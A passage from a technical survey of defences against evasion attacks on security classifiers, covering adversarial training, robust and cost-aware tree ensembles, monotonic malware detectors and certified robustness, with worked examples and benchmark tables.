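3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each feature increases the loss.
4. Move every feature a small, fixed distance in the harmful direction.
5. If a feature has gone beyond the budget, put it back at the limit. This is the *projection*.
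6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, often ten times, then update the weights on the altered batch.

Suppose a linear detector has weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0. A malicious flow, labelled +1, has features x = (1, 0.5), so its score is 1.5 and its logistic loss is 0.20. The attacker can change each feature by a budget of at most 0.3. To raise the loss, the attacker lowers the first feature and raises the second. Starting from x, steps of 0.1 lead to (0.9, 0.6), (0.8, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.8). A fourth step would exceed the budget, and the projection would undo it. At (0.7, 0.8) the score is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44. The score has fallen by 0.9, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, in line with the dual-norm rule.

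A single step of 0.3 would have reached the same point, because a linear model's gradient always points in the same direction. A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, so PGD takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

For a malicious example, the defender then adds (1 − p)·x to the weights and 1 − p to b, where p is the model's predicted probability that the example is malicious. This update assumes a learning rate of 1, which is larger than usual. The table compares an update on the original flow with an update on the attacked copy.

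| | Weights | b | Sum of absolute weights | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2.00, −1.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| After an update on the original | 2.18, −0.91 | 0.18 | 3.09 | 0.32 |
| After an update on the attacked copy | 2.25, −0.72 | 0.35 | 2.96 | 0.23 |

Both updates help. The second helps more, partly because a larger loss produces a larger update. But only the second reduces the sum of the weights, which limits what an attacker can do with small changes to every feature. Both updates also raise b, which would cause false alarms if the batch contained no benign flows to lower it again.

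### TRADES

Madry's formula contains only attacked examples, so the defender cannot say how much ordinary accuracy he is willing to give up. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes this an explicit choice. It starts from the observation that errors under attack come from two groups of examples: those that the model gets wrong anyway, and those that it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push them across. The loss has one term for each group:

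L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

D measures how much the model's prediction changes under attack, regardless of the true label. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions before and after the attack are identical. In the example above, the detector gives the original flow an 82% chance of being malicious and the attacked copy 65%, so D is 0.07. With β = 1, the total loss is 0.27, about three-quarters of it from the ordinary term. With β = 6, the total is 0.63, about two-thirds of it from the attack term, so training focuses mainly on reducing how much predictions change under attack.

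### The record on images

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks the progress of these methods on images. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 (about 3%) of its range. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack.

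| Model | Accuracy without attack | Best known accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Current leader, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The TRADES model has the same architecture as the Madry model, but its accuracy is nine points higher under attack and about two points lower without it, though it was tested with a marginally smaller attack budget. The top-scoring model is a much larger network that also trained on 300 million synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best accuracy under attack is only 42.66%.

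*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls RobustBench the reference benchmark for robustness, but the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024 (Bunzel, *VanillaBench*, 2026). Even its top-ranked model misclassifies about a quarter of the images when they are altered in ways most people would struggle to see.

### Attacks that respect the rules of a table

Ordinary PGD treats the columns of a table as if they were interchangeable numbers, like pixels. It therefore produces impossible records, such as one with a packet count of 6.3 or a protocol halfway between TCP and UDP.

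Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use four kinds of rule to describe a valid record: which features are fixed, what range of values each feature may take, what type it is (continuous, whole number or category), and how features relate to one another. The attack sets the gradient to zero for fixed features, as *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) describes. Whole numbers need rounding, preferably towards the original value so that the change stays within the budget, and a category must change completely or not at all.

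Relations between features are harder to enforce, and the attack handles them in two ways. First, it maximises the classification loss minus a penalty for each broken rule, and the penalty grows with the size of the violation. In a phishing detector, for example, a host name cannot be longer than the web address that contains it. If the attack makes the host name 25 characters long and the address 20, the penalty could be 5, which pushes the next step back towards a valid record. Second, after every step, the attack recalculates features that follow exactly from others, such as bytes per second.

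An earlier attack called CPGD already used penalties, but it rarely succeeded. Simonetto and colleagues' improved version, CAPGD, starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, carries some momentum from one step to the next, and begins from both the original record and a random point nearby. They also used MOEVA, a genetic search that needs only the model's outputs. It keeps a population of altered records and breeds from those that best combine fooling the model, staying close to the original and obeying the rules. The combined attack, CAA, tries CAPGD first and runs MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails.

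The table shows how often three undefended neural networks still recognised the records in the attacked class.

| Task and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| Loan requests, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

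A team that tested only with CPGD would have concluded that all three networks were robust. The botnet result is more worrying, because even the improved gradient attack found nothing while the search succeeded every time. However, searching is slow. On the phishing data, CAPGD took about one second, compared with 75 seconds for MOEVA and 17 for CAA. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) has since applied the same attacks to large pretrained models for tables.

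### Retraining without gradients

When a model has no useful gradient, or a detector gives outsiders only a score, the defender can use a search such as MOEVA to find successful attacks, retrain on them, and repeat until a new round finds few. Tong and colleagues also retrained their PDF detectors in rounds on successful attacks.

This method trains each version of the model on attacks against the previous version, whereas the min–max method attacks the current weights at every step. The new version may have weaknesses that those attacks did not exploit, so one round is rarely enough. Each round also takes a lot of computation, because MOEVA tries about 10,000 altered records for every original with Simonetto and colleagues' settings. Decision trees have no gradient either, but their structure allows more direct methods, which the next section covers.

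### TabularBench and hidden false alarms

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to test more than 200 neural networks on five tasks: detecting botnets, phishing addresses and Windows malware, scoring loans, and predicting survival in intensive care. On the phishing task, adversarial training with PGD seems to work very well. The first two columns below show the share of phishing addresses that each network still caught under attack. The last two show its false positive rate without attack, calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

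| Network | Caught under attack, ordinary training | Caught under attack, adversarial training | False positives, ordinary training | False positives, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% | 56.7% | 6% | 8% |
| RLN | 10.8% | 56.2% | 6% | 9% |
| VIME | 49.5% | 69.8% | 7% | 8% |
| STG | 58.0% | 90.0% | 9% | 22% |
| TabNet | 11.0% | 91.8% | 5% | 59% |

The two networks that look strongest under attack also had the largest increases in false alarms. TabNet flags more than half of all legitimate addresses, which helps explain why few phishing addresses get past it. The benchmark's main scores do not reflect these false alarms because they cover only the attacked class. The gains for TabTransformer and RLN are more believable, since their false positive rates rose by only two or three points.

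Training can also fail in the opposite direction. On the loan data, the adversarially trained TabNet stopped flagging any bad loans, but its accuracy was still 79.9% because about 80% of borrowers repay.

On intensive-care data, one of the few medical examples, adversarial training raised TabTransformer's accuracy on attacked patient records from 45.9% to 65.1%, with little change in its performance on unaltered records. The attacks changed rows in a table, so the result does not show that anyone could tamper with a hospital's measurements in this way.

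Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding synthetic records during training. This usually helped when combined with adversarial training, but no method of generating the records was always best. The simplest method, which mixes the features of two real records from the same class, came first in 7 of 20 comparisons, more often than several elaborate generators.

### How many features to change: Android malware

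When a malware detector uses yes-or-no features, an attacker cannot shift every feature slightly, so simulating an attack means choosing which features to flip and how many. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) studied this problem in *DeepTrust* for a competition run by the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a research network. Entrants trained detectors on 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019. The detectors were then tested on apps from 2020 to 2022 and had to keep the false positive rate at or below 1%.

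The apps had 1.46 million DREBIN features. To save time, the researchers used each batch several times in a row, updating both the weights and the simulated attack on every pass. The attack could change at most k features per app, chosen either at random or by steepest gradient. It did not remove features that an app needs to work.

Choosing the most sensitive features worked better than choosing features at random. Against an attacker who could change 25 features, the best network trained this way caught about 2.5 times as much malware as an ordinary network, compared with 1.9 times for the best random version. This is probably because few of the 1.46 million features strongly affect the score. If 1,000 of them did, a random choice of 100 would miss all 1,000 about 93% of the time, and the network would learn from an attack that had no effect. The advantage almost disappeared against an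 attacker who could change 100 features, where both versions caught a little under twice as much malware as the ordinary network.

With two passes per batch, limits of 75 and 100 changed features both worked well. With ten passes, a limit of 25 did well, but limits of 75 and 100 cut the detection of unaltered malware to below 50%, probably because the altered apps no longer resembled real ones. Some of the gain came from flagging more apps. The network trained with a limit of 100 had a false positive rate of 1.6%, compared with 0.4% for the ordinary network.

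The competition system, also called DeepTrust, combines two neural networks and an anomaly detector. It flags an app immediately if the first network, which is strongly trained, gives it a score of at least 0.78. Otherwise, the second network, which is more lightly trained, and the anomaly detector examine the app. If they do not reach a decision, the system applies a lower cut-off of 0.5 to the first network's score. The table shows detection rates when the attacker could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features.

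| Detector | False positive rate | No attack | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.4% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.4% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Strongly trained network alone | 1.7% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| DeepTrust | 1.0% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |

DeepTrust won this part of the competition but missed four-fifths of the malware under the strongest attack. In a separate test, where the attackers edited working apps, it caught 77.7%, almost as many as without attack, while the next-best detector caught 35.8%. The attackers in both tests used a genetic search guided by the detector's score, which is a poor guide for DeepTrust because the score can come from either of its two networks. An attacker who knew the design could target both networks directly, but neither test included such an attack.

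### An intrusion detector from 2026

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of normal and attack traffic. Half of the main loss came from original flows and half from copies altered by PGD. The limit on how far PGD could change each feature rose from zero to 0.3 standard deviations as training progressed. The researchers also penalized each layer whose output changed a lot under attack, and learned the weight of each penalty during training.

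The network trained adversarially with layer penalties was 95.0% accurate without attack, slightly better than the 94.2% of an ordinary network. Under PGD, its accuracy fell to 33.2%, compared with 8.9% for the ordinary network and 28.7% for adversarial training without the penalties.

Even these figures may be too favourable. The test attack took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move each feature at most 0.1 from its random starting point, a third of the budget. A one-step attack that used the whole budget cut accuracy further, to 31.5%. The layer penalties' weights also fell from 1 to about −19 during training, and a penalty with a negative weight rewards the network for reacting strongly to attacks, so the extra 4.5 points probably came from something else in the training. The attack also edited feature values freely, including protocol names encoded as numbers.

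### Budget, steps and cost

The budget should come from the threat model, with a separate limit for each feature where some are harder for an attacker to change than others. If the budget is too small, the model is safe only against attackers who make small changes. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the budget on the phishing data from 0.5 to 5, the adversarially trained TabNet went from catching 91.8% of attacked addresses to catching none. If the budget is too large, the altered examples stop resembling their class, as happened with the Android apps. Starting low and raising the budget gradually, as Nasir and colleagues did, lets the model learn the ordinary task first.

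The number of steps times the step size should be well above the budget, so that the search can cover the full budget. Madry's formula uses only attacked examples, while Nasir and colleagues gave original and attacked examples equal weight. An even split is a sensible start for a detector that must keep false alarms low. The team can also leave benign examples unaltered, since an intruder rarely wants harmless traffic to look malicious.

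The inner search takes up most of the training time. Ten steps of PGD need ten extra gradient calculations for every ordinary one, so training takes roughly 11 times as long. For Nasir and colleagues' 65,865 training flows and 20 passes through the data, that means about 13 million extra calculations on top of 1.3 million. This is manageable for a small network but not for a very large one. DeepTrust adapts its reuse of batches from "free" adversarial training, which needs less computation and reaches 41.47% accuracy under attack on RobustBench, compared with 44.04% for Madry's method on the same architecture. Whichever method the team chooses, the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

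### Signs that the training has failed

The accuracy lost to adversarial training is easy to overlook because researchers usually compare robust models with one another. Bunzel compared the models on RobustBench with undefended networks of the same architecture. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs), and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. A team should likewise compare its own detector with an undefended version, with both set to the same false positive rate.

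**Robustness to only one attack** is also common. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that training on examples from a specific attack can overfit the model to that type of attack. For example, PGD training gave Li and colleagues' Windows detector no protection against real file edits. The team should therefore reserve at least one different kind of attack for testing only.

A model can also overfit to its training examples. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), an image classifier's accuracy on attacked test images peaked just after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped, and then fell as training continued. The remedy is to attack each saved version of the model on held-out data and keep the most accurate one.

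Misleading gradients are the hardest failure to notice. Training can produce a model whose gradient is close to zero or points the wrong way, so PGD misses damaging changes that exist near the input. One warning sign is a one-step attack that does more damage than a ten-step one, as in Nasir and colleagues' test. Another is a gradient-free search that succeeds where PGD fails, as on the botnet data. Attacks transferred from a substitute model can also expose the problem. RobustBench lists an image classifier that scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% once testers added attacks transferred from the model it was built on.

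## Robust tree ensembles, monotonic classifiers and provable guarantees

Many detectors for tabular data are built from decision trees. A tree tests one feature at a time, for example whether the longest idle time is above 5.5 seconds, and the results lead to a leaf that holds a score. Random forests average the scores of many trees, while boosting adds trees one by one to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A small change to an input usually leaves the score unchanged, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

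A team can still add attacked examples to the training data, as Vitorino and colleagues did with their tree ensembles. But in boosting, examples created partway through training affect only the later trees, and the vulnerable early trees stay in the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that this is why an earlier attempt failed. Their method instead simulates the attack each time it chooses a split.

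### The robust split

Ordinary decision tree training tries many thresholds on each feature and keeps the one that best separates the classes. The robust version assumes an attacker can shift every value by up to ε. For each threshold, it moves the nearby examples in the most damaging way, then keeps the threshold that still separates the classes best.

Suppose a tree is trained on six flows. The benign ones have idle times of 1, 2 and 5 seconds, and the malicious ones 6, 7 and 8. The tree flags every flow whose idle time is above a threshold, and each idle time can shift by up to 1 second.

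| Threshold | Errors without attack | Errors after the worst shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 6.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2 | 3 |

Ordinary training sets the threshold at 5.5 seconds, which classifies every flow correctly when there is no attack. Accuracy falls to 67% if an attack makes the flows at 5 and 6 seconds swap places. Robust training sets the threshold at 3.5 seconds. No flow is within a second of that threshold, so accuracy is 83% with or without an attack, but the benign flow at 5 seconds always causes a false alarm.

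That choice depends on the assumption that benign flows can move too, but an intruder has little reason to move them. If only malicious flows can move, 5.5 and 3.5 each make one error under attack, and 5.5 is better when there is no attack. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) lets the user choose whether benign examples can move and set different limits for increases and decreases.

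In practice, trees score a split by information gain or a loss instead of counting errors, which makes the worst arrangement of examples harder to find. With 20 examples near a threshold, there are more than a million ways to place them on either side. For boosted trees, Chen, Zhang and colleagues check only four: leave the examples alone, move them all left, move them all right, or swap the two sides. At the threshold of 5.5, these give 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, so the swap is the worst. With more examples, checking only these four can miss a worse arrangement.

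The table shows some of their results for boosted trees. The last two columns give the average size of the smallest successful attack that a search found. An attack's size is the largest change it makes to any feature, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.168 | 0.406 |
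| Web spam | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| RNA sequences | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.053 | 0.062 |
| Particle collisions | 76.0% | 70.9% | 0.014 | 0.022 |

On web spam, robust splitting doubled the change an attacker needs to make and lowered accuracy by about one point. An attacker can still evade the average decision by shifting every feature by 5% of its range. On the RNA data, robust splitting lowered accuracy by more than eight points and increased robustness only slightly.

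### A separate budget for each feature

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single ε with two limits per feature, one for increases and one for decreases. An expert rates the cost of each change as negligible, low, medium or high, and higher-cost changes get tighter limits. When the training algorithm tests a threshold, it places each example that could cross it on whichever side makes the split worse.

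They tried this on about 420,000 tweets containing links, described by 25 features. A spammer can tweet less at negligible cost, but tweeting much more attracts attention, so they rated the cost of an increase as medium. Spammers also put many landing pages on the same few servers, run by hosts that ignore complaints. Spreading the pages out means renting more of these servers, which they rated as a high cost.

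To test the models, they used an exact solver to find the lowest-cost successful attack, weighting each change by its cost. The attacker in the table below could not make high-cost changes. The first column gives the limits used in training as percentages of each feature's range. For the cost-aware models, these limits are listed in order from negligible to high cost.

| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Average attack cost |
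|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Same limit for all, 3% | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| Same limit for all, 10% | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, 8/4/2/0% | 98.2% | 2.1% | 0.099 |
| Cost-aware, 12/6/3/0% | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, 32/16/8/0% | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0.034 |

The paper's main result is a 10.6-fold increase in attack cost, from 0.010 to 0.106, but the model that achieves it raises more than four times as many false alarms as the ordinary one. The 8% version achieves nearly the same attack cost with half as many false alarms, so it looks like the better choice. The model with the highest attack cost uses a uniform 10% limit and flags 12% of harmless links. The researchers did not set the models to a common false positive rate, so some of the gains probably come from flagging more links.

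Larger limits can also backfire, as the last row shows. The test attack used the same cost ratings as training, so a wrong rating would make the model look stronger than it is.

### Monotonic classifiers

A *monotonic classifier* is a model whose suspicion score can never fall when chosen features increase. If adding content can only increase those features, an attacker cannot evade the model by adding content. Let x be the features of a file that the detector flags, so g(x) ≥ 0, and x′ its features after the attacker has added something:

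1. Adding content lowers no feature, so x ≤ x′ for every feature.
2. The score never falls when features rise, so g(x′) ≥ g(x) ≥ 0, and the detector still flags the file.

This holds even if the attacker knows the whole model and adds as much as he likes. A linear detector satisfies line 2 if it has no negative weights. XGBoost can enforce line 2 for boosted trees by limiting the scores on each side of a split.

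A monotonic classifier's guarantee holds only if an attacker's additions cannot lower the feature values. Averages and proportions break this condition. For example, a filler packet lowers the average gap between packets. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* tested monotonic boosted trees on a standard set of Windows file features that includes proportions, and the trees resisted only 73.5% of attacks. With 40 hand-picked features whose values are hard to reduce, they resisted all of them.

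But ordinary boosted trees with the same 40 features already resisted 99%. They also scored a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one 92.3% of the time (a measure called AUC), compared with 76.2% for the monotonic trees. The constraint raised measured robustness by one point and lowered AUC by 16 points. It also provides a guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet, as long as they only add content.

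### What the constraint costs

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) used 1.1 million Windows programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. It examined 13 categories of features and kept the eight that an attacker can easily change in at most one direction, which left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

The researchers had to rewrite some features. An attacker can easily strip Microsoft's signature from a program but not add it, so the researchers set the feature to 1 when the signature is missing. A program can load a library at start-up or while running, and an attacker can easily switch between the two, so the researchers merged both into one feature.

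They trained on 500,000 scans made before a given date and tested on the next 40,000, then repeated this for five dates. The table shows averages. The combined detector raises an alarm if either an ordinary or a monotonic model does, and its figures are calculated from the paper's results for each date.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Malware caught that adding content cannot hide |
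|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all features | 74.6% | 0.9% | No guarantee |
| Monotonic, reduced features | 61.9% | 1.0% | 61.9% |
| Combined | 75.2% | 1.0% | 56.0% |

Incer and colleagues attribute the 13-point drop to making the model secure, but the monotonic model also had half as many features, so the monotonicity constraint may account for only part of the drop. The combined detector avoids almost all of the drop when there is no attack. If attackers add content, it is still guaranteed to catch 56% of the malware, but it could lose the other 19 points of its detection rate.

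A model with this guarantee can still go out of date. When Incer and colleagues tested the monotonic model from March 2013 on programs from June 2014, it detected 44% of the malware with a false positive rate of 4.6%. A monotonic model trained just before the test detected 57%, with a false positive rate of 1.1%.

*More Is Never Less* again measured how much monotonicity reduces detection performance, this time on about 225,000 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. Its detector, MalSets, uses a neural network to turn each feature of an app into 200 numbers. It takes the highest value in each position across all the app's features, then adds these maximums up with positive weights. An extra feature can raise a maximum but never lower it. The table compares F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Every detector learned from 400 newly labelled apps each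 month.

| Detector | F1 without attack | F1 when every malicious app is altered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 38.1 | 9.1 |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1 | 36.7 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 |

The constraint still lowers performance by about ten points, but MalSets matches ordinary boosted trees when there is no attack, partly because it can use features that first appear after training. Most detectors use a fixed list, here of 10,000 features. For 32% of malicious apps, some harmless app contains every listed feature that the malicious app has, so a monotonic detector must score the harmless app at least as high. With all features available, the share fell to 3%.

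### Attacks that remove or disguise content

The proof does not cover an attacker who removes features. Microsoft, which uses monotonic models itself, likewise says that an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade one. Removing them is harder than adding harmless ones, but EvadeML did it automatically with PDFs.

Disguising a feature has the same effect as removing it. For example, an attacker hid "/JS" from PDFRate by writing it in hexadecimal. A program can also replace the Windows call CreateFile with the similar CreateFileEx, which lowers the count of the first call and raises the count of the second. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* suggests learning combinations of features that such swaps cannot lower, such as the total of both counts. Its detector, ERDALT, resisted 96% of attacks with an AUC of 93.0%, but it learns from known attacks, so it offers no guarantee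 against new kinds of swap.

Monotonicity suits malware detection better than detection of the slow attack, which is suspicious because it sends so little traffic. A detector whose score could only rise as traffic increased would miss it.

### Guarantees for a fixed budget

*Certified robustness* is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated budget alters the model's decision. A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness because it shows only that one search found no such change.

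**Interval bounds** follow the whole range of possible inputs through a neural network. If each input can move by up to ε from x₀, the output of a layer with weights W and constants b stays within an interval with

centre = W·x₀ + b and half-width = |W|·ε

as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains. The interval then becomes the input to the next layer, and the decision is certified if the correct answer wins even at the worst end of the final interval. The slow attack scores 1.0 on a detector with weights 2, 1 and −2, so with ε = 0.1 its score must stay between 0.5 and 1.5, and the alarm is certain. With several layers, the intervals become too wide. If two neurons both output the same value and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but the interval runs from −2ε to 2ε. Networks therefore need special training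 to keep the intervals narrow. The training set-up in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, raises the budget gradually over the first 100 of 200 passes through the data.

**Randomised smoothing** works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that get this answer, no change with an L2 size below

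R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If p is below 0.5, the model gives no answer. With σ = 0.25, about 91% of noisy copies of the slow attack would trigger the alarm, so R = 0.25 × 1.33 = 0.33, which is exactly the shortest straight-line attack found earlier. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepts a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too high. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, R cannot exceed about 0.80 with these settings.

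**Exact checking** is possible for trees because each leaf covers a box of feature values. A solver picks one leaf from each tree so that the boxes overlap and the total score changes the decision, while keeping the change to the input as small as possible. If it proves that no such combination exists within the budget, the decision is certified. An ordinary search can overestimate the change needed. On the handwritten 2s and 6s, Chen, Zhang and colleagues' search gave an average of 0.168 for the ordinary model, while the exact solver gave 0.064. However, exact checking can be slow. Chen, Wang and colleagues note that one example can take up to an hour, and the solver timed out on the web spam model, which had 100 trees. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that checking a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and that the time grew exponentially with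 the size of the model. Boosted trees were faster to check than random forests but also less robust.

### What certificates cover in 2025 and 2026

Most progress on large models has been with images. Lipschitz networks limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input. If the score can change by at most 3 per unit of distance, a score of 1.0 is safe up to a distance of 0.33. Computing this certificate takes a single run of the model. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrowing gap between these guarantees and the robustness that other models show in tests. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to models with a billion parameters. The main criticism of Lipschitz networks had been their poor results on ImageNet, and some of the ImageNet comparisons in *LipNeXt* use only 400 classes.

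Researchers have improved smoothing by cleaning up the noisy copies before classifying them, usually with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) used this approach to set records for L2 certificates on three image benchmarks, including ImageNet.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) says that smoothing remains largely unexplored for security data, although it lists several malware detectors that use it, including one for PDFs. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* reports that an earlier version of smoothing for Windows malware significantly reduced accuracy. In network intrusion detection, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that the share of decisions it could certify was up to 30 percentage points lower than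 the share that survived its test attacks. Part of this gap comes from using only 200 noisy copies for each certificate, and part from calculating the two shares differently.

### A certificate is only as good as its budget

Certified budgets are often small. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an L2 change of 0.25. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, a change of this size shifts each value by about one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. RobustBench tests adversarially trained models against changes of up to eight steps per value.

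For many attackers, the size of the change hardly matters. The certificate for the slow attack covers shifts of up to 0.1 in each feature, but one filler packet lowers idle time from 0.9 to 0.45, so the intruder gets in even though the certificate is correct. Malware authors don't need small changes either, because nobody looks at a file's code before opening it.

An attack budget is more useful when it counts real edits. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) measured distance by changes to the tree of objects inside a PDF, and trained a classifier with guarantees for small distances. The training also made evasion harder for attackers who exceeded those distances. The researchers chose the distances carefully because guarantees that are too broad cause more false alarms.

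### Which approach suits which system

Cost-aware trees are a sensible first choice for tables of numerical features that an attacker can shift up or down, such as flow statistics. The team can take the limits on these shifts from the threat model, try small limits first, and compare the models at the same false positive rate. If the ensemble is small enough, the team should use an exact solver for the final check.

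If attackers mainly add content, as with Android apps and many PDFs, a monotonic model is worth its drawbacks, preferably alongside an ordinary one, as in Incer and colleagues' combined detector. The team should first test whether hand-picked features already give enough protection. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* judged an ordinary random forest with such features to be the best compromise. It had an AUC of 94.6% and resisted 98.5% of attacks.

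Numerical certificates make most sense when something outside the model limits how much an input can change, such as a sensor's known maximum error. Interval bounds suit small neural networks that can be trained for the purpose, while smoothing suits existing models when slower decisions are acceptable. Smoothing with 10,000 copies per decision is impractical for live traffic, since certifying 50,000 network flows an hour would take 500 million model runs an hour. If an attacker can change a feature without limit, a certificate that covers only small changes won't help, and the team should remove the feature or make its effect monotonic.

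## Using robust features and robust training together

Selecting features and training against simulated attacks both take time, so a team needs to know whether doing both stops more attacks than either alone. The direct test is to build four detectors from the same data: one with neither defence, two with one defence each, and one with both. Very few published studies do this. In the fullest, Vitorino and colleagues ran a version of the test with four kinds of tree ensemble on four datasets of network traffic.

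### Four versions of one detector

Their first feature set contains 24 timing features that all four datasets share, such as idle times and gaps between packets. The second contains the features that passed their statistical selection: 26 for CICIDS2017 and its corrected version, and 22 for the other two datasets. On CICIDS2017, the selected set keeps 18 of the 24 timing features and adds eight others, including destination port, connection flag, header size and payload size.

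For adversarial training, the researchers used A2PM, a tool that learns the ranges of values in each class of traffic and keeps its changes within them. It made one copy of each malicious training flow with a single feature changed. The test attack used the same tool but kept altering the malicious test flows until the model classified them all as benign or 15 rounds had passed. The table shows the results on CICIDS2017 for XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees.

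| Features | Training | Detection rate, no attack | Detection rate under attack | False positive rate | False alarms per million benign flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ordinary | 88.9% | 0.03% | 2.78% | 27,800 |
| Timing | Adversarial | 78.1% | 76.5% | 0.26% | 2,600 |
| Selected | Ordinary | 98.3% | 8.15% | 0.97% | 9,700 |
| Selected | Adversarial | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0.84% | 8,400 |

Using robust features and robust training together caught the most attacked flows. The other three models also caught the most with both defences, between 96% and 97%, compared with between 12% and 46% with the selected features alone.

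After adversarial training, the attack barely lowered XGBoost's detection rate with either feature set. Under attack, the rate was 76.5% with timing features and 97.6% with the selected ones, and this 21-point gap was almost as wide before the attack, at 19.5 points. The selected features therefore mainly raised XGBoost's detection rate with or without the attack, while adversarial training provided most of the resistance. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, gained resistance from both the selected features and adversarial training. After adversarial training, the attack cut its detection rate from 77.3% to 60.1% with timing features, but only from 97.1% to 96.9% with the selected ones.

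### More attacks caught or fewer false alarms

The version with selected features and ordinary training is easy to reject because it raises the most false alarms of the three defended versions and misses over 90% of attacked flows. Choosing between the other two is harder. On Axelsson's imaginary site, with a million records a day and about 20 intrusions, adversarial training with timing features would catch about 15 attacked intrusions and raise 2,600 false alarms. Both defences together would catch 19 or 20 but raise 8,400 false alarms, which is nearly 1,400 more for each extra intrusion caught.

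An operator that can automate its first response, for example by asking a suspicious client to log in again, might accept the extra alarms. If a person has to read every alarm, the version with fewer alarms may catch more in practice, since analysts who can't keep up start excluding things from review.

Vitorino and colleagues did not set the models to a common false positive rate, so teams may not have to make this choice. A team could raise the combined model's cut-off until it also gave 2,600 false alarms per million, and the model might still catch more than 76.5% of attacked flows. In all four models, adversarial training lowered both the false positive rate and the detection rate on unaltered traffic, as a higher cut-off would. The low alarm count with timing features may therefore be partly due to the model raising alarms less readily in general.

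### The clearest success

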